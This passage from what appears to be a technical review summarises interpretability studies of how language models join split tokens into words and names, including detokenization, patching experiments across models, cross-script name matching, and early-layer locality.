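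Sakata and colleagues ran one causal test. They asked Llama-2 13B (40 layers) which of two entities "X" referred to, such as San Diego or San Francisco, and replaced the state at "X" with the state from a real mention of one of them, as in a Patchscope. Accuracy peaked at about 74 per cent with states from layer 4, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model can therefore use these early states to choose between entities. But it was only slightly more accurate on entities with better-separated clusters (a correlation of 0.18), so the clusters account for little of its success.

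### The same person in two scripts

Names in different scripts are a harder test because they may share no tokens. Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (*Same Entity, Different Script*, 2026) collected 601 pairs of names for the same person, such as a usual name and a birth name. Each name had an established form in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. The researchers asked models whether the two names referred to the same person, and included pairs of names for different people as a check.

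With questions in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1 per cent of the matching pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5 per cent in Devanagari. It rejected nearly all pairs of different people in both scripts. The results for English questions show that crossing between scripts is not the main obstacle:

| Scripts of the two names | Matching pairs recognised |
|---|---|
| Both Devanagari | 28.2% |
| Devanagari, then Latin | 61.3% |
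| Latin, then Devanagari | 66.0% |
| Both Latin | 56.3% |

Much of the failure comes from how readily the model answers "yes". With questions in Marathi, adding one constant to the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits raised its average accuracy on matching and non-matching Devanagari pairs from 52.5 to 87.9 per cent. In a second test, the model recognised only 5.3 per cent of 374 matching name pairs in Malayalam script, yet it scored a matching pair higher than a non-matching one 92.5 per cent of the time. The model may therefore have connected the names even when it answers wrongly.

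Token count does not explain the difference between scripts either. Devanagari names have about three times as many tokens as Latin ones, but automatically converting them to Latin letters, which shortened them considerably, did not reliably help, while using the established Latin spelling did. Familiarity seems to matter more than length, as it did when Morand and colleagues had models regenerate names.

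To find where the script affects the answer, Gopal and colleagues copied states from runs with a name in Latin letters into runs with both names in Devanagari. In layers 10 to 18 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, patching the second name raised the "yes" score relative to "no" by about 3 points, while patching the first had almost no effect. The second position still mattered most when they swapped the names, probably because it is the first position where the model can compare both. From layer 18, the effect weakened and began to move to the question mark.

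This comparison happens later than the grouping that Sakata and colleagues measured, and it need not involve identifying either person. When Gopal and colleagues copied in the wrong person's state, the effect was clearly smaller than with the right person's state only for questions in Marathi. For Hindi and English questions, they could not distinguish the two effects. These tests covered only 12 to 24 pairs per language, because they needed pairs that the model consistently got wrong with the name in Devanagari and right with the name in Latin script.

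Gopal and colleagues also directly compared reading names from the model's states with intervening on those states. A probe at the second name, trained only on Latin letters, averaged 93 per cent accuracy on matching and non-matching Devanagari pairs. A simple spelling comparison did equally well, but in a stricter test with more similar names it scored 80 per cent, while a probe at the question mark scored 91. The researchers then patched the state at the second name in layer 16, with questions in Marathi. Patching the full state raised the "yes" score by 2.54 points. Changing the state only along the direction to which the answer was most sensitive raised it by 1.30, while changing it only along a probe's direction had no measurable effect. They caution that this does not prove the model never uses the probe's direction, since the result also depends on how far the Latin and Devanagari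 states differ along it.

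## Split words: how fragments become one word

Experiments on names have to judge success indirectly, because nobody knows what a model's hidden state for Diana should look like. Ordinary words offer a better standard. Llama-2-7b has a single token for "poor", but an experimenter can also split the word into two tokens, "po" and "or". If the hidden state at "or" comes to resemble the usual state at "poor", the model has combined the fragments into one word, a process researchers call detokenization.

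### Where the idea came from

In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) trace the term "detokenization" to Elhage and colleagues, who in 2022 described neurons in a model's first layers that responded to words such as "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian".

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) chose 21 two-word terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", that mean something different from their separate words. They then trained probes to find MLP neurons in Pythia models that fire on the pair but not when either word appears with a different word. Many single neurons made this distinction almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

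Several such neurons together can identify a phrase that one alone cannot. Gurnee and colleagues added up the activations of three neurons from one layer, and the total separated "social security" nearly perfectly from every other token combination they observed. This works because only one phrase of a given length can end at a given token, and the three neurons respond to few of the same phrases besides "social security". Their examples cover all 21 terms and come from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers. Nanda and colleagues later expected to find the same sharing of neurons for athletes' names, though the evidence here comes from reading activations, not changing them.

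In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) propose that all language models go through four stages, starting with detokenization. When they deleted single layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped neighbouring ones, the models generally kept 72 to 95 per cent of their prediction accuracy, but changes to the first layer were catastrophic.

That sensitivity is weak evidence for detokenization. The athlete experiments showed that Pythia's first MLP amounts to a second embedding table, so later layers would fail without the first layer even if no fragments were being joined. Lad and colleagues' more relevant finding is that early attention heads concentrate more on the five preceding tokens than later ones do. They warn that the boundaries between their stages are fuzzy.

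### Reading the whole word at its last fragment

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested the idea on thousands of words, mainly in Llama-2-7b (32 layers). They first asked whether the model distinguishes words from nonwords, which they made by shuffling the fragments of real words, keeping beginnings at the beginning and endings at the end. A simple classifier compared the state at the last fragment with its nearest neighbours. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers and reached 89 per cent at layer 13.

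They then took words that have their own token and split them at random into two to five fragments, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". To identify the current word rather than the next one, they read the last fragment's state with a version of the logit lens that compares it with the model's input embeddings. The nearest embedding belonged to the original word in over 80 per cent of cases at layer 15, and in at least one layer for 93.2 per cent of the words. The model had also seen the 100 tokens before each word, but the results were only slightly lower without them.

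Typos were harder to resolve. When two letters of "development" are swapped, the model receives "develpoment" as "de", "vel", "p" and "oment". At the best layers, about 40 per cent of misspelled words matched the correct word, and 66 per cent did so in at least one layer.

Words that normally take several tokens have no embedding to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes with a prompt to repeat a word, and inserted the last fragment's state in place of that word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the right word in 64 per cent of cases. It never did so for 22.6 per cent of the words, which Kaplan and colleagues take as a hint that the model has no internal entry for them. The model may have joined some of these words but been unable to spell them out from a single vector, as happened with names. The distinction also matters for studies such as *Model Internal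 Sleuthing* (2025), which use the last fragment's state to represent a split word.

Two measurements indicate how the model joins the fragments. In layers 1 and 2, the last fragment of a two-token word attends more to the first fragment than a single-token word attends to the word before it, but in layers 3 to 17 it attends less. The MLP outputs begin to resemble the whole word a few layers before the hidden state does.

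Kaplan and colleagues tested the MLPs' role by ablation. They split words such as "eating" into a root and an ending, found the MLP outputs that the logit lens decoded as the whole word, and set them to zero. This affected only about 5 per cent of the layers, but the share of words they could recover from the hidden state fell from 85 to 18 per cent. Removing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had little effect. The result is weaker evidence than it looks because they used the same lens to choose the outputs and to measure the effect, and removing outputs that decode as "eating" is bound to make "eating" harder to decode.

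A second ablation avoids this problem by measuring the model's answers. Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries that have a single token and asked for their capitals:

| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Country name as one token | 95% |
| Country name split in two | 88% |
| Split, random MLP outputs removed | 74% |
| Split, outputs resembling the country removed | 41% |

The model evidently uses what these MLPs add. The random control is imperfect because it draws on layers of any depth, and early MLPs may matter more than later ones for many reasons, but the extra loss of 33 points is large.

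The joined state can also replace the fragments, because it contains most of what the model needs from them. Kaplan and colleagues converted such states into new embeddings for multi-token words and added these words to the model's vocabulary without changing its existing weights. After they briefly trained a correction to the new embeddings, the model predicted 51.9 per cent of tokens in Wikipedia text correctly, compared with 52.2 per cent originally. When they used the average of the fragments' embeddings instead, with the same training, accuracy was 47.3 per cent.

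### Patching pairs of split words

None of this identifies the parts of the model that join "po" and "or". Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, looked for them in Llama-2-7b. Their measure of success, canonicity, compares the state $s$ at the last fragment of a split word with the state $w$ at the same word's single token, both taken after layer 30:

$$\text{canonicity} = \frac{s \cdot w}{\lVert s \rVert\, \lVert w \rVert}$$

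This is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Busigin and Pinter count layers from 0, so layer 1 is the second layer and layer 30 is the second to last of 32.

Canonicity predicts the model's behaviour well. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's most likely next token was the same as after the whole word 78 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent in the lowest fifth. The position of the split can determine whether the model continues as it would after the whole word. After "ad|vanced" (the bar marks the split), it predicts words such as "technology", much as it does after "advanced". After "advance|d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". "Show|n" fails in a similar way while "sh|own" succeeds, so a split at a grammatical boundary can work worse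 than one elsewhere in the word.

For their main experiment, Busigin and Pinter made pairs of words that share one fragment. In each pair, the model joins one word well and the other badly. "Po|or", with a canonicity of 0.91, and "err|or", with 0.48, share the last fragment. The patching then goes as follows:

1. Run "po|or" and save the output of layer 1's attention at "or".
2. Run "err|or" and replace the attention output at the same place with the saved one.
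3. Let the other layers run, and compare the state at "or" after layer 30 with the state for the whole word "poor".

The embedding of "or" is identical in the two runs, so the patch can only transfer what attention has brought from "po". On average, it raised the similarity to the successful word from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful split itself scored 0.91, so the patch closed this share of the gap:

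$$\frac{0.69-0.44}{0.91-0.44} \approx 0.53$$

No other single component had nearly as large an effect. The best MLP, in layer 2, closed 28 per cent of the gap, and patches before layer 1 had no effect. The model's top prediction also matched the one for the whole word in 27.6 per cent of cases after the patch, compared with 3.5 per cent before it and 3.9 per cent when the patch came from an unrelated word.

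Early heads attend to the preceding token in all kinds of text, so the effect might not be specific to split words. To check, Busigin and Pinter patched ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that applies to both cases, the patch closed 6.2 per cent of the gap for these sequences and 50.8 per cent for split words.

Other pairs share the first fragment, such as "fo|lder", which the model joins well (0.94), and "fo|od", which it joins badly (0.51). Attention in layer 1 brings nearly the same vector from "fo" in both runs, and copying its output closed only 1 per cent of the gap. Copying the output of layer 1's MLP closed 53 per cent.

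Busigin and Pinter report that only the patch in layer 1 produced a meaningful reconstruction. This suggests that the layer 1 MLP's output does more than identify the last fragment. The fragments "lder" and "od" differ from the start, so if identifying the last fragment were enough, copying the layer 0 MLP's output, which also depends on that fragment, should have helped too. When Busigin and Pinter set the layer 1 MLP's output to zero at the last fragment of successful splits, canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the layer 0 MLP caused a similar drop, but removing any MLP after layer 3 made almost no difference.

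Three attention heads in layer 1 account for most of the transfer from the first fragment. Head 27 alone closed 17 per cent of the gap, and heads 24 and 28 together closed 7 per cent, but all three at once closed 39 per cent. The runs differed in what these heads read from the first fragment, not in how strongly the heads attended to it. The heads' output is only slightly aligned with the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. This suggests that attention carries a signal specific to "po" to the last position, rather than the whole word "poor", and the MLP then combines that signal with "or".

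### Longer words and other models

Busigin and Pinter also split words into as many as six fragments. To measure how many layers these need, they copied the whole hidden state at the last fragment, one layer at a time, and noted the first layer at which this closed 80 per cent of the gap. For pairs that differ only in the first fragment, such as "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion", this was layer 2 with two fragments, layer 5 with three and layer 6 with six. The distance between the differing fragment and the last one also matters, since three-fragment pairs that differ only in the middle fragment needed three layers after the first.

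The last fragment can attend to the first directly, so the fragments between them might play no part. To test this, Busigin and Pinter took words that the model joins well and replaced the states at the middle fragments with those from the unsuccessful partner. The middle fragments are the same in both words, so the swap changes only what their states have picked up from the first fragment. Canonicity at the end of the word fell by up to 9 per cent in three-fragment words and 21 per cent in five-fragment words. Each middle position mattered for two or three layers, starting about one layer later than the position before it. The middle fragments therefore pass on information from the first, though the modest losses suggest that much of it also travels by other routes.

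The same division of labour between attention and MLPs appeared in all twelve models they tested, but at different depths. The depth depended on how a model represents the positions of tokens. Older models usually add a learned vector for each position number to the token's embedding. Most newer ones use rotary encoding (RoPE), which makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens. ALiBi, a third method, reduces attention as distance grows. The table shows the layer at which patching closed 80 per cent of the gap in seven of the models, counted from 0:

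| Model | Positions | Layers in model | Two fragments | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | RoPE | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7b | RoPE | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia 1B | RoPE | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

All six RoPE models needed fewer layers than all five with learned positions. Size and training data do not explain this difference. GPT-J, which uses RoPE, and GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. Busigin and Pinter suspect that RoPE gives attention heads direct access to the distance between tokens, so they can pick out the preceding token immediately, while a model with learned positions must first compute that distance. They have not tested this explanation.

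The contrast is clearer in layer counts than as a share of the model. Pythia 1B finishes joining two-fragment words in its fourth layer, a quarter of the way through, while GPT-2 XL finishes in its eighth, a sixth of the way through. Meng and colleagues found that the effect of a name's last token peaked at layer 15 in GPT-2 XL. That peak may be so deep partly because the model joins tokens slowly, as it doesn't finish joining three fragments until layer 14 or four until layer 17.

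Kamoda and colleagues found traces of the process in a model's weights, without running any text through it. They studied the first attention layer of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and learned positions. Before normalisation into weights, the attention that a head $h$ pays from token $i$ to token $j$ is a sum of six terms, one of which depends on the two tokens' embeddings $e$ and hardly at all on their positions:

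$$T_{ij} = \frac{e_i\, W_h\, e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

Here $W_h$ is a matrix that they calculated from the head's weights, and the two $\sigma$ are scaling factors. They computed this term for every possible preceding token in the 50,257-token vocabulary. In head 7, "iens" has the strongest affinity for "sap", as in "sapiens". "Jackson" has the strongest affinities for "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", so the first layer's weights already favour connecting the parts of some people's names. The head's affinities also matched the frequency of word pairs in real text, with an average AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Terms that depend on position favour nearby tokens, so the head tends to select a token that is both close and a likely partner.

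An affinity shows where a head is likely to attend, but it doesn't show that the model has joined the fragments. In GPT-2 Large and XL, Busigin and Pinter closed only 2.3 per cent of the gap by copying the last fragment's state after layer 1. Suitable attention in the first layer is probably just the start of the process in this family. Kamoda and colleagues also point out that a whole-word token has no fragments to collect, and that their analysis doesn't explain what stops the model from collecting earlier tokens in such cases.

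### Predicting which splits fail

By layer 2 of Llama-2-7b, the state at the last fragment already indicates whether the model will succeed. Busigin and Pinter compared the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity to the fifth with the lowest. They subtracted the average state for failures from the average for successes and used the difference as a probe direction. The probe separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. A probe fitted to isolated words still scored 0.91 on new words in sentences.

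These scores leave out the middle three fifths of splits, which should be the hardest to classify. The test words were not in the probe's training data, but their last fragments may have been, so the probe may have partly learned that fragments such as "d" and "n" often fail. The probe can read the outcome from this direction, but that does not show that the model uses the direction to join the fragments.

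### Why the layer numbers differ

For Llama-2-7b alone, these studies put the joining of a word at layers 1 to 2, layers 5 to 7 and layer 15. The results are compatible, because each method has a different requirement:

| Method | Words | Layer | What the state must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Two-fragment artificial splits | 1–2 | Let the remaining layers finish the word |
| Patchscopes | Natural multi-token words | 5–7 | Work as an input that the model can repeat |
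| Logit lens with input embeddings | Artificial splits | 15 | Lie closer to the word's embedding than to any other |

A state that Busigin and Pinter patch at layer 2 passes through another 28 layers before they measure canonicity, so it only needs to contain enough information for those layers to complete the word in the usual way. In Kaplan and colleagues' Patchscopes test, the state enters at the bottom of the model, where it has to work in place of an embedding. Their logit lens test is the most demanding in one respect, because no layers remain to process the state, so it must already be close to one particular embedding. Nothing requires a model to move the state there, so layer 15 is a poor estimate of when the word becomes usable.

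The words and context also differ, but the attention measurements support this reading. Kaplan and colleagues found increased attention to earlier fragments in layers 1 and 2, the same depth at which Busigin and Pinter's patches take effect.

### Stored words or composed words

Both groups think that attention gathers the fragments and that MLPs turn them into a word, but they disagree about how the MLPs do this. Kaplan and colleagues argue that the model retrieves the word from an inner lexicon stored in the MLPs' weights. Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP composes the word continuously from the signal and the last fragment, and that their results rule out retrieving discrete entries.

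MLP outputs resemble the whole word before the hidden state does, and removing them harms the model's answers. Both findings are evidence for retrieval. In the typo experiment, an MLP output matched the intended word in at least one layer for 70 per cent of the words. The separation of words from nonwords also points to memory, because both consist of the same fragments. However, the ablation with the most dramatic result used words like "eating", which a model could compose from "eat" and "ing" by a general rule without having stored them.

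Busigin and Pinter's main evidence for composition comes from multiplying the output of layer 1's MLP by a factor between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at 1, and then declined. They argue that retrieving a stored entry would have produced a step or a threshold. But they scaled the output after the MLP had computed it, so even a word retrieved whole from a table would appear gradually as the factor increased. A better test would vary the input in small steps from the signal for "err" to the one for "po" and check whether the output changes abruptly. It would also have to look at individual words, since an average over many thresholds can look smooth.

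Languages that tokenizers divide very finely provide more direct evidence of intermediate steps. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, report that the Qwen3 tokenizer needs about ten times as many tokens for Odia as for the same content in English. They applied Patchscopes at every fragment and found that models often form larger pieces before the full word. For "Layla", split into "L", "ay" and "la", they could read "Lay" at the second token in the first layer and "Layla" at the third token in the fifth. They saw the same pattern in languages from English to Gujarati, and conclude that a model's lexicon is compositional rather than a list that either contains a word or doesn't.

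The second token cannot attend to "la", so it could not represent more than "Lay". It is surprising that the model forms a repeatable unit there at all. The model may build "Layla" from that unit or from the separate letters, though the relays in Busigin and Pinter's longer words suggest that middle positions do contribute.

The two accounts are more similar than their wording suggests. Nothing about "po" and "or" in general implies the meaning of "poor", so the weights must contain something specific to the pair, however the MLP combines them. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" because they say it combines several vectors to form a word, unlike a dictionary with one entry per key, and may store the same word in several layers. Gurnee and colleagues' neurons fit either description, since each responds to many phrases and only their sum identifies one. It is still disputed whether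 any part of an MLP represents "poor" as a unit, and neither group has tested this directly.

### Recovering words from single characters

The most extreme way to split a text is into single characters. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models questions in this form, without further training. At each layer, they collected the five most likely tokens that the logit lens gave at every character. Their recovery score is the share of the question's original tokens $T$ that appear anywhere in this collection $P^{\ell}$:

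$$R^{\ell} = \frac{|T \cap P^{\ell}|}{|T|}$$

A token might appear in the collection by chance at some unrelated place in the question. When they counted it only at its own characters, the scores were slightly lower but the pattern across layers was the same. These are the results for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, with the best recovery score at any layer:

| Model | Normal accuracy | Change with characters | Recovery |
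|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | −5.9 points | 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.3% | −9.1 points | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.9% | −33.4 points | 57.7% |

Gemma recovered most tokens in its early layers. Qwen and Llama recovered about a quarter of them early and most of the rest much later. Their best recovery scores were similar, but Llama lost far more accuracy, so the amount of recovery alone does not determine how much accuracy a model loses.

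Yang and colleagues tested whether the models use the recovered words by removing them. At each word's characters, they subtracted the hidden state's component along that word's output vector, in every layer from a chosen one through the last. Accuracy fell substantially when they started in the early layers but hardly at all when they started late. The few words available early therefore seem to matter more in Qwen and Llama than the many that appear later. But starting early also disturbs more layers, so a control that removed unrelated directions would make the evidence stronger.

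They also blocked attention among the characters of the same word. Blocking it in just the first five layers lowered recovery in all three models, and accuracy fell most when the blocking began early. As in the patching results for Llama-2-7b, the joining starts with attention between neighbouring fragments, even when they are single letters.

### How far this applies to names

Canonicity is measured against a word's single token, so Busigin and Pinter could test only words that have one. This excludes most names and many rare words and technical terms. They say they do not know whether the same mechanism handles words that are always split into several tokens.

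The model may process an artificial split like "po|or" differently from words and names that are normally split. The tokenizer usually keeps "poor" whole, so the model has had little training on "po|or". It has been trained on "Northeastern" in the same four pieces many times, and could have learned to join them more reliably or in other layers. A name also refers to a particular person or place, so even if the model joins "Jordan" to "Michael" in much the same way as "or" to "po", it still has to identify which Michael Jordan the text means.

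The nearest comparison is with the athletes' names in Pythia 2.8B, where attention finished first and the MLPs kept combining the tokens until about layer 6. Two other Pythia models, with 24 and 32 layers, finished combining two-fragment words by layer 3. The steps happened in the same order for names and words, and names seem to take a few layers longer, though the experiments used different measures.

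## Unfinished words and names: how token completeness changes early processing

When a model processes "Michael Jordan" from left to right, nothing at "Jordan" indicates whether the name has ended, because later text cannot alter a token's hidden state. Early layers can therefore respond only to whether the tokens so far already form something familiar, rather than to completeness itself.

A token can leave its word or name unfinished in several ways. In "Layla", "ay" is a fragment inside a word, and in "The Space Needle", "Space" is a whole word inside a name. "York" completes the name "New York", but that name may itself be part of a longer one, such as "New York Times". Early layers seem to collect nearby tokens in all these cases, and the cases differ mainly in how far the layers combine them.

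### Cutting off the distant context

Nanda and colleagues had noticed that adding "Mr" before "Michael Jordan" made little difference to the hidden state at the end of the name. In the fifth post of *Fact Finding*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested a broader hypothesis. It says that the first 10 to 20 per cent of the layers mainly process recent tokens, whatever the token, and that text more than about ten tokens back comes in later. The test has three steps:

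1. Run the model on a passage from the Pile and save the hidden state at one token after each layer.
2. Cut the passage down to its last five or ten tokens, ending at the same token, and run the model again.
3. Compare the two hidden states layer by layer.

If $x$ is the state with the full passage, $y$ the state with the shortened one and $\mu$ the average state over all tokens, the comparison is

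$$\text{similarity} = \frac{(x-\mu)\cdot(y-\mu)}{\lVert x-\mu\rVert\,\lVert y-\mu\rVert}$$

This measure is cosine similarity after subtracting the mean. Hidden states often share a large common component, so even unrelated tokens would look similar without the subtraction. The team suggests squaring the result to interpret it. If a state held 100 independent pieces of information, a similarity of 0.9 would mean the two runs shared about 81 of them.

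With five tokens left, the similarity was clearly higher in early layers than in later ones. It fell gradually between layers 0 and 10, roughly levelled off, and rose again in the last layer. The series mainly studies Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers. But the similarity never reached 1, and even with ten tokens it was usually not close. Early layers therefore specialise only partly in nearby text. Some long-range processing at this depth was to be expected, since the first of GPT-2 small's 12 layers is known to have an attention head that detects repeated tokens.

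The four tokens before the current one already affect its state just after layer 0. The team tested this by also cutting the passage down to the current token alone, preceded only by the marker that opens a text. Similarity was much lower than with five tokens, even at that point. The token's embedding therefore doesn't explain the high similarity in early layers. Each layer adds only a small update to the embedding, so removing context could change little at first even if no layer specialised in anything, but then one token should have done about as well as five.

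The median similarity hid large differences between tokens. After layer 0, with ten tokens of context, tokens made up only of letters had extremely high similarity. Common words such as "of" and "the" had notably lower similarity, and punctuation was lower still. The team offer several guesses about the reasons:

- Alphabetic tokens are often fragments, which the model may have to join before it can do much else with them. A comma or a common word usually has a clear meaning already, so long-range processing can start earlier.
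- Commas may summarise the clause before them, which can be longer than ten tokens, and pronouns may carry information about the person they refer to.
- Models sometimes use an early full stop or newline as a "resting position", with a very large hidden state. Cutting the passage may turn an ordinary full stop into one of these, which would lower the similarity without any long-range processing.

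The result for common words partly reflects how the team chose them, because it compiled the list of 23 words by repeatedly looking for tokens with unusually low similarity. More importantly, the alphabetic group mixes fragments with complete words such as "table". The experiment shows that tokens likely to need joining depend mostly on nearby text at first, but it does not compare a fragment in the middle of a word with one at the end.

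Locality can also increase with depth, depending on how it is measured. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) estimated how much each word contributes, through each layer, to a model's prediction. In all four models tested, the share of the most recent words grew with depth. This can be true even if early hidden states contain mostly local information, because what a hidden state contains can differ from what matters for the next word. The Google DeepMind team suggested a similar explanation for the rise in their last layer. They guessed that the model may drop its longer-range information at the end because the next token often depends mostly on the few tokens before it.

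### The fragment before the last

Kaplan and colleagues compared finished and unfinished words more directly by separating words from nonwords in Llama-2-7b (32 layers). At the last fragment, the two began to separate between layers 2 and 6, and accuracy reached 89 per cent at layer 13.

To check whether the classifier was detecting only that certain tokens often occur together, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last token of words with three or more tokens, such as the "h" in "un", "h" and "appiness". The opening tokens of a word also often occur together, so a classifier that relied on this should still have worked. Its accuracy was only 61 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They conclude that the high score at the last token depends on the presence of a whole word.

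The two figures are not fully comparable. A shuffled nonword may begin exactly like a real word, so that no classifier could tell them apart before the last fragment. The second test also left out two-token words, which make up over half of the set, so the classifier had fewer training examples. The low score shows that the state at an unfinished fragment contains little evidence about whether the fragments will form a real word, but not that the early layers do less processing there.

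A classifier trained on hidden states can find a distinction that is much weaker in the model's own predictions, so a good score at the last fragment doesn't mean that the model itself makes good use of the distinction. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) tested how well models that read fragments and models that read single characters could tell words from nonwords. The fragment models did much worse when the items appeared without a sentence around them. They caught up only when the measure was how unexpected an item was in a sentence.

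Busigin and Pinter scaled the output of the layer 1 MLP in Llama-2-7b (counting layers from 0) and found that the change mattered at the last fragment of a two-fragment word but had almost no effect at the first. This is partly because attention in layer 1 does the main transfer of information from the first fragment to the last before that layer's MLP runs, so the MLP's output at the first fragment comes too late to be included.

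Busigin and Pinter also measured how long the first fragment matters by copying its whole hidden state from a word that the model joins well into one that it joins badly. The copy stopped making much difference by layer 1 or 2 in models with rotary position encoding, and by layers 5 to 8 in models with learned positions. In Agarwal's experiments on factual prompts, the entity's own position mattered until well past the middle of every model. An unfinished fragment seems to serve mainly as a source of information for the last fragment in early layers, whereas later tokens keep using a finished name through much of the model. But the two studies used different models, and Busigin and Pinter looked only at the word's last fragment. Later tokens may still use the first fragment, for instance to copy the spelling.

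Some unfinished fragments are more than sources, such as the "Lay" that Mehta and colleagues read partway through "Layla". If the tokens so far form a unit that is common in the model's training data, early layers may join them whether or not the word continues.

### Words inside a name

Feucht and colleagues tested their probes separately on the first, middle and last tokens of names in Llama-2-7b. They report that tokens such as "Star" in "Star Wars" do not show the erasure that occurs at the last token. In their appendix, they say slightly more cautiously that first and middle tokens do show a drop, but a less drastic one.

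Middle tokens of a name provide better evidence than first tokens. The token before a first token lies outside the name, so a model that combines names wouldn't be expected to merge the two. At a middle token, such as "iff" in "The Eiffel Tower", part of the name has already appeared. If early layers merged each new piece with everything before it, the probes should fail there too, but they mostly succeed.

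Erasure requires several tokens that together form something the model treats as a unit. Completeness alone does not cause it, since one-token names are complete but show no erasure.

This would also explain some odd entries in the vocabulary lists that Feucht and colleagues extracted from erasure. The list for Llama-2-7b includes "Eurocop", presumably the start of "Eurocopter", with a score of 0.64, close to the list's highest. The list for Llama-3-8b includes "an unincorpor", which almost has to continue as "unincorporated". In both cases the method selected the unfinished string over the complete one. A model may well treat a string as a unit as soon as only one ending is likely. But each of these strings occurred only twice in 500 articles, and the scores are noisy, so they are only weak evidence.

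Models may also process the openings of names differently from other tokens. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The description of what activates one expert includes words that begin multi-word names. The expert could respond to these words without any information about what follows, because some words begin names far more often than others. The description also doesn't show what the expert contributes.

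### Guesses before the name is complete

Feucht and colleagues suggest that a model may already identify the Eiffel Tower at the token "iff", but they did not test this, and few experiments have looked for such early guesses in names.

The closest is the "City of Lights" example by Morand and colleagues. Besides "Lights", they applied their Entity Lens to the unfinished tokens before it, in Phi-2 (32 layers):

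| State after layer | At "City" | At "of" | At "Lights" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | City | City | City of Lights |
| 11 | City | City of | Paris, the City of Light |
| 21 | City | City of | City of Lights |
| 26 | City | City of | Paris |
| 32 | The City | City of | Paris |

No sign of Paris appears before "Lights". This is reasonable because "City of" could begin many names, so we can infer little from this example about a more distinctive opening such as "The Eiff". The lens may also miss an early prediction, since Morand and colleagues trained it to reproduce a name as it appears in the text rather than to complete it.

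At layers 21 and 26, the logit lens applied at "of" gave "New" as the next token, perhaps on the way to "City of New York". The model can predict a continuation while the Entity Lens still finds only "City of" in the same state, so a next-token prediction is poor evidence that the model has settled on an entity.

The wrong guess also came too late to interfere. Attention in layer 6 at "Lights" can read only what the first five layers wrote at "of". A prediction that appears at layer 21 can reach "Lights" only from layer 22 onwards, long after "City of Lights" has become readable there. A guess can help or hinder the resolution of a name only if it forms in the early layers of an unfinished token, and the experiments on names have hardly tested for guesses there.

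If such a guess is wrong, the model can correct it only at "Lights" or later. An experiment on revision would need to use names with a misleading opening, decode the wrong entity at an early token, remove it with a patch, and check whether the last token then resolves sooner. None of the name studies described here has done this.

Two kinds of result can be mistaken for early guesses. Ghandeharioun and colleagues decoded wrong entities from "Alexander the Great", but they did so from the last token, when the name was already complete. The Entity Lens produced "the United States of America" from the embedding of "of" alone, before any layer had run.

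A decoder that can see the text is even less reliable. Morand and colleagues gave the decoder the whole sentence in a second example, "Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot meet, the latter tells". At layer 6, it produced "Mandel" for the second token of "Mandelbrot" and the full name for the third, one token before the name was complete. But it also produced "Mandelbrot" for the bare embedding of "and", which comes before the name and cannot contain it. The decoder must have copied the name from the sentence in that case, and it could have done the same at the third token.

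### When a longer name follows

The state at "York" is the same in "New York" and "New York Times" if the preceding text and the tokenization are the same. If early layers resolve "New York" to a place, they do so in both cases, and the model must identify the newspaper at "Times". Sakata and colleagues avoided this limit by giving the model each sentence twice.

The same limit applies to words. When Mehta and colleagues added word pieces to a model's vocabulary, they had to choose which hidden state to turn into the new embedding for a piece such as "cat", which is a word but also begins "caterpillar". They expected the state from the complete word to capture the meaning better. Preferring that state raised reading test scores by 0.5 to 0.7 points in Amharic, Gujarati and Odia, and lowered them by 0.5 in Burmese. The small effect is unsurprising because the two states are identical if both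 words start with the same tokens after the same text. The choice matters only if the tokenizer splits the words differently, the text before them differs, or the piece comes later in a word, like "the" in "either".

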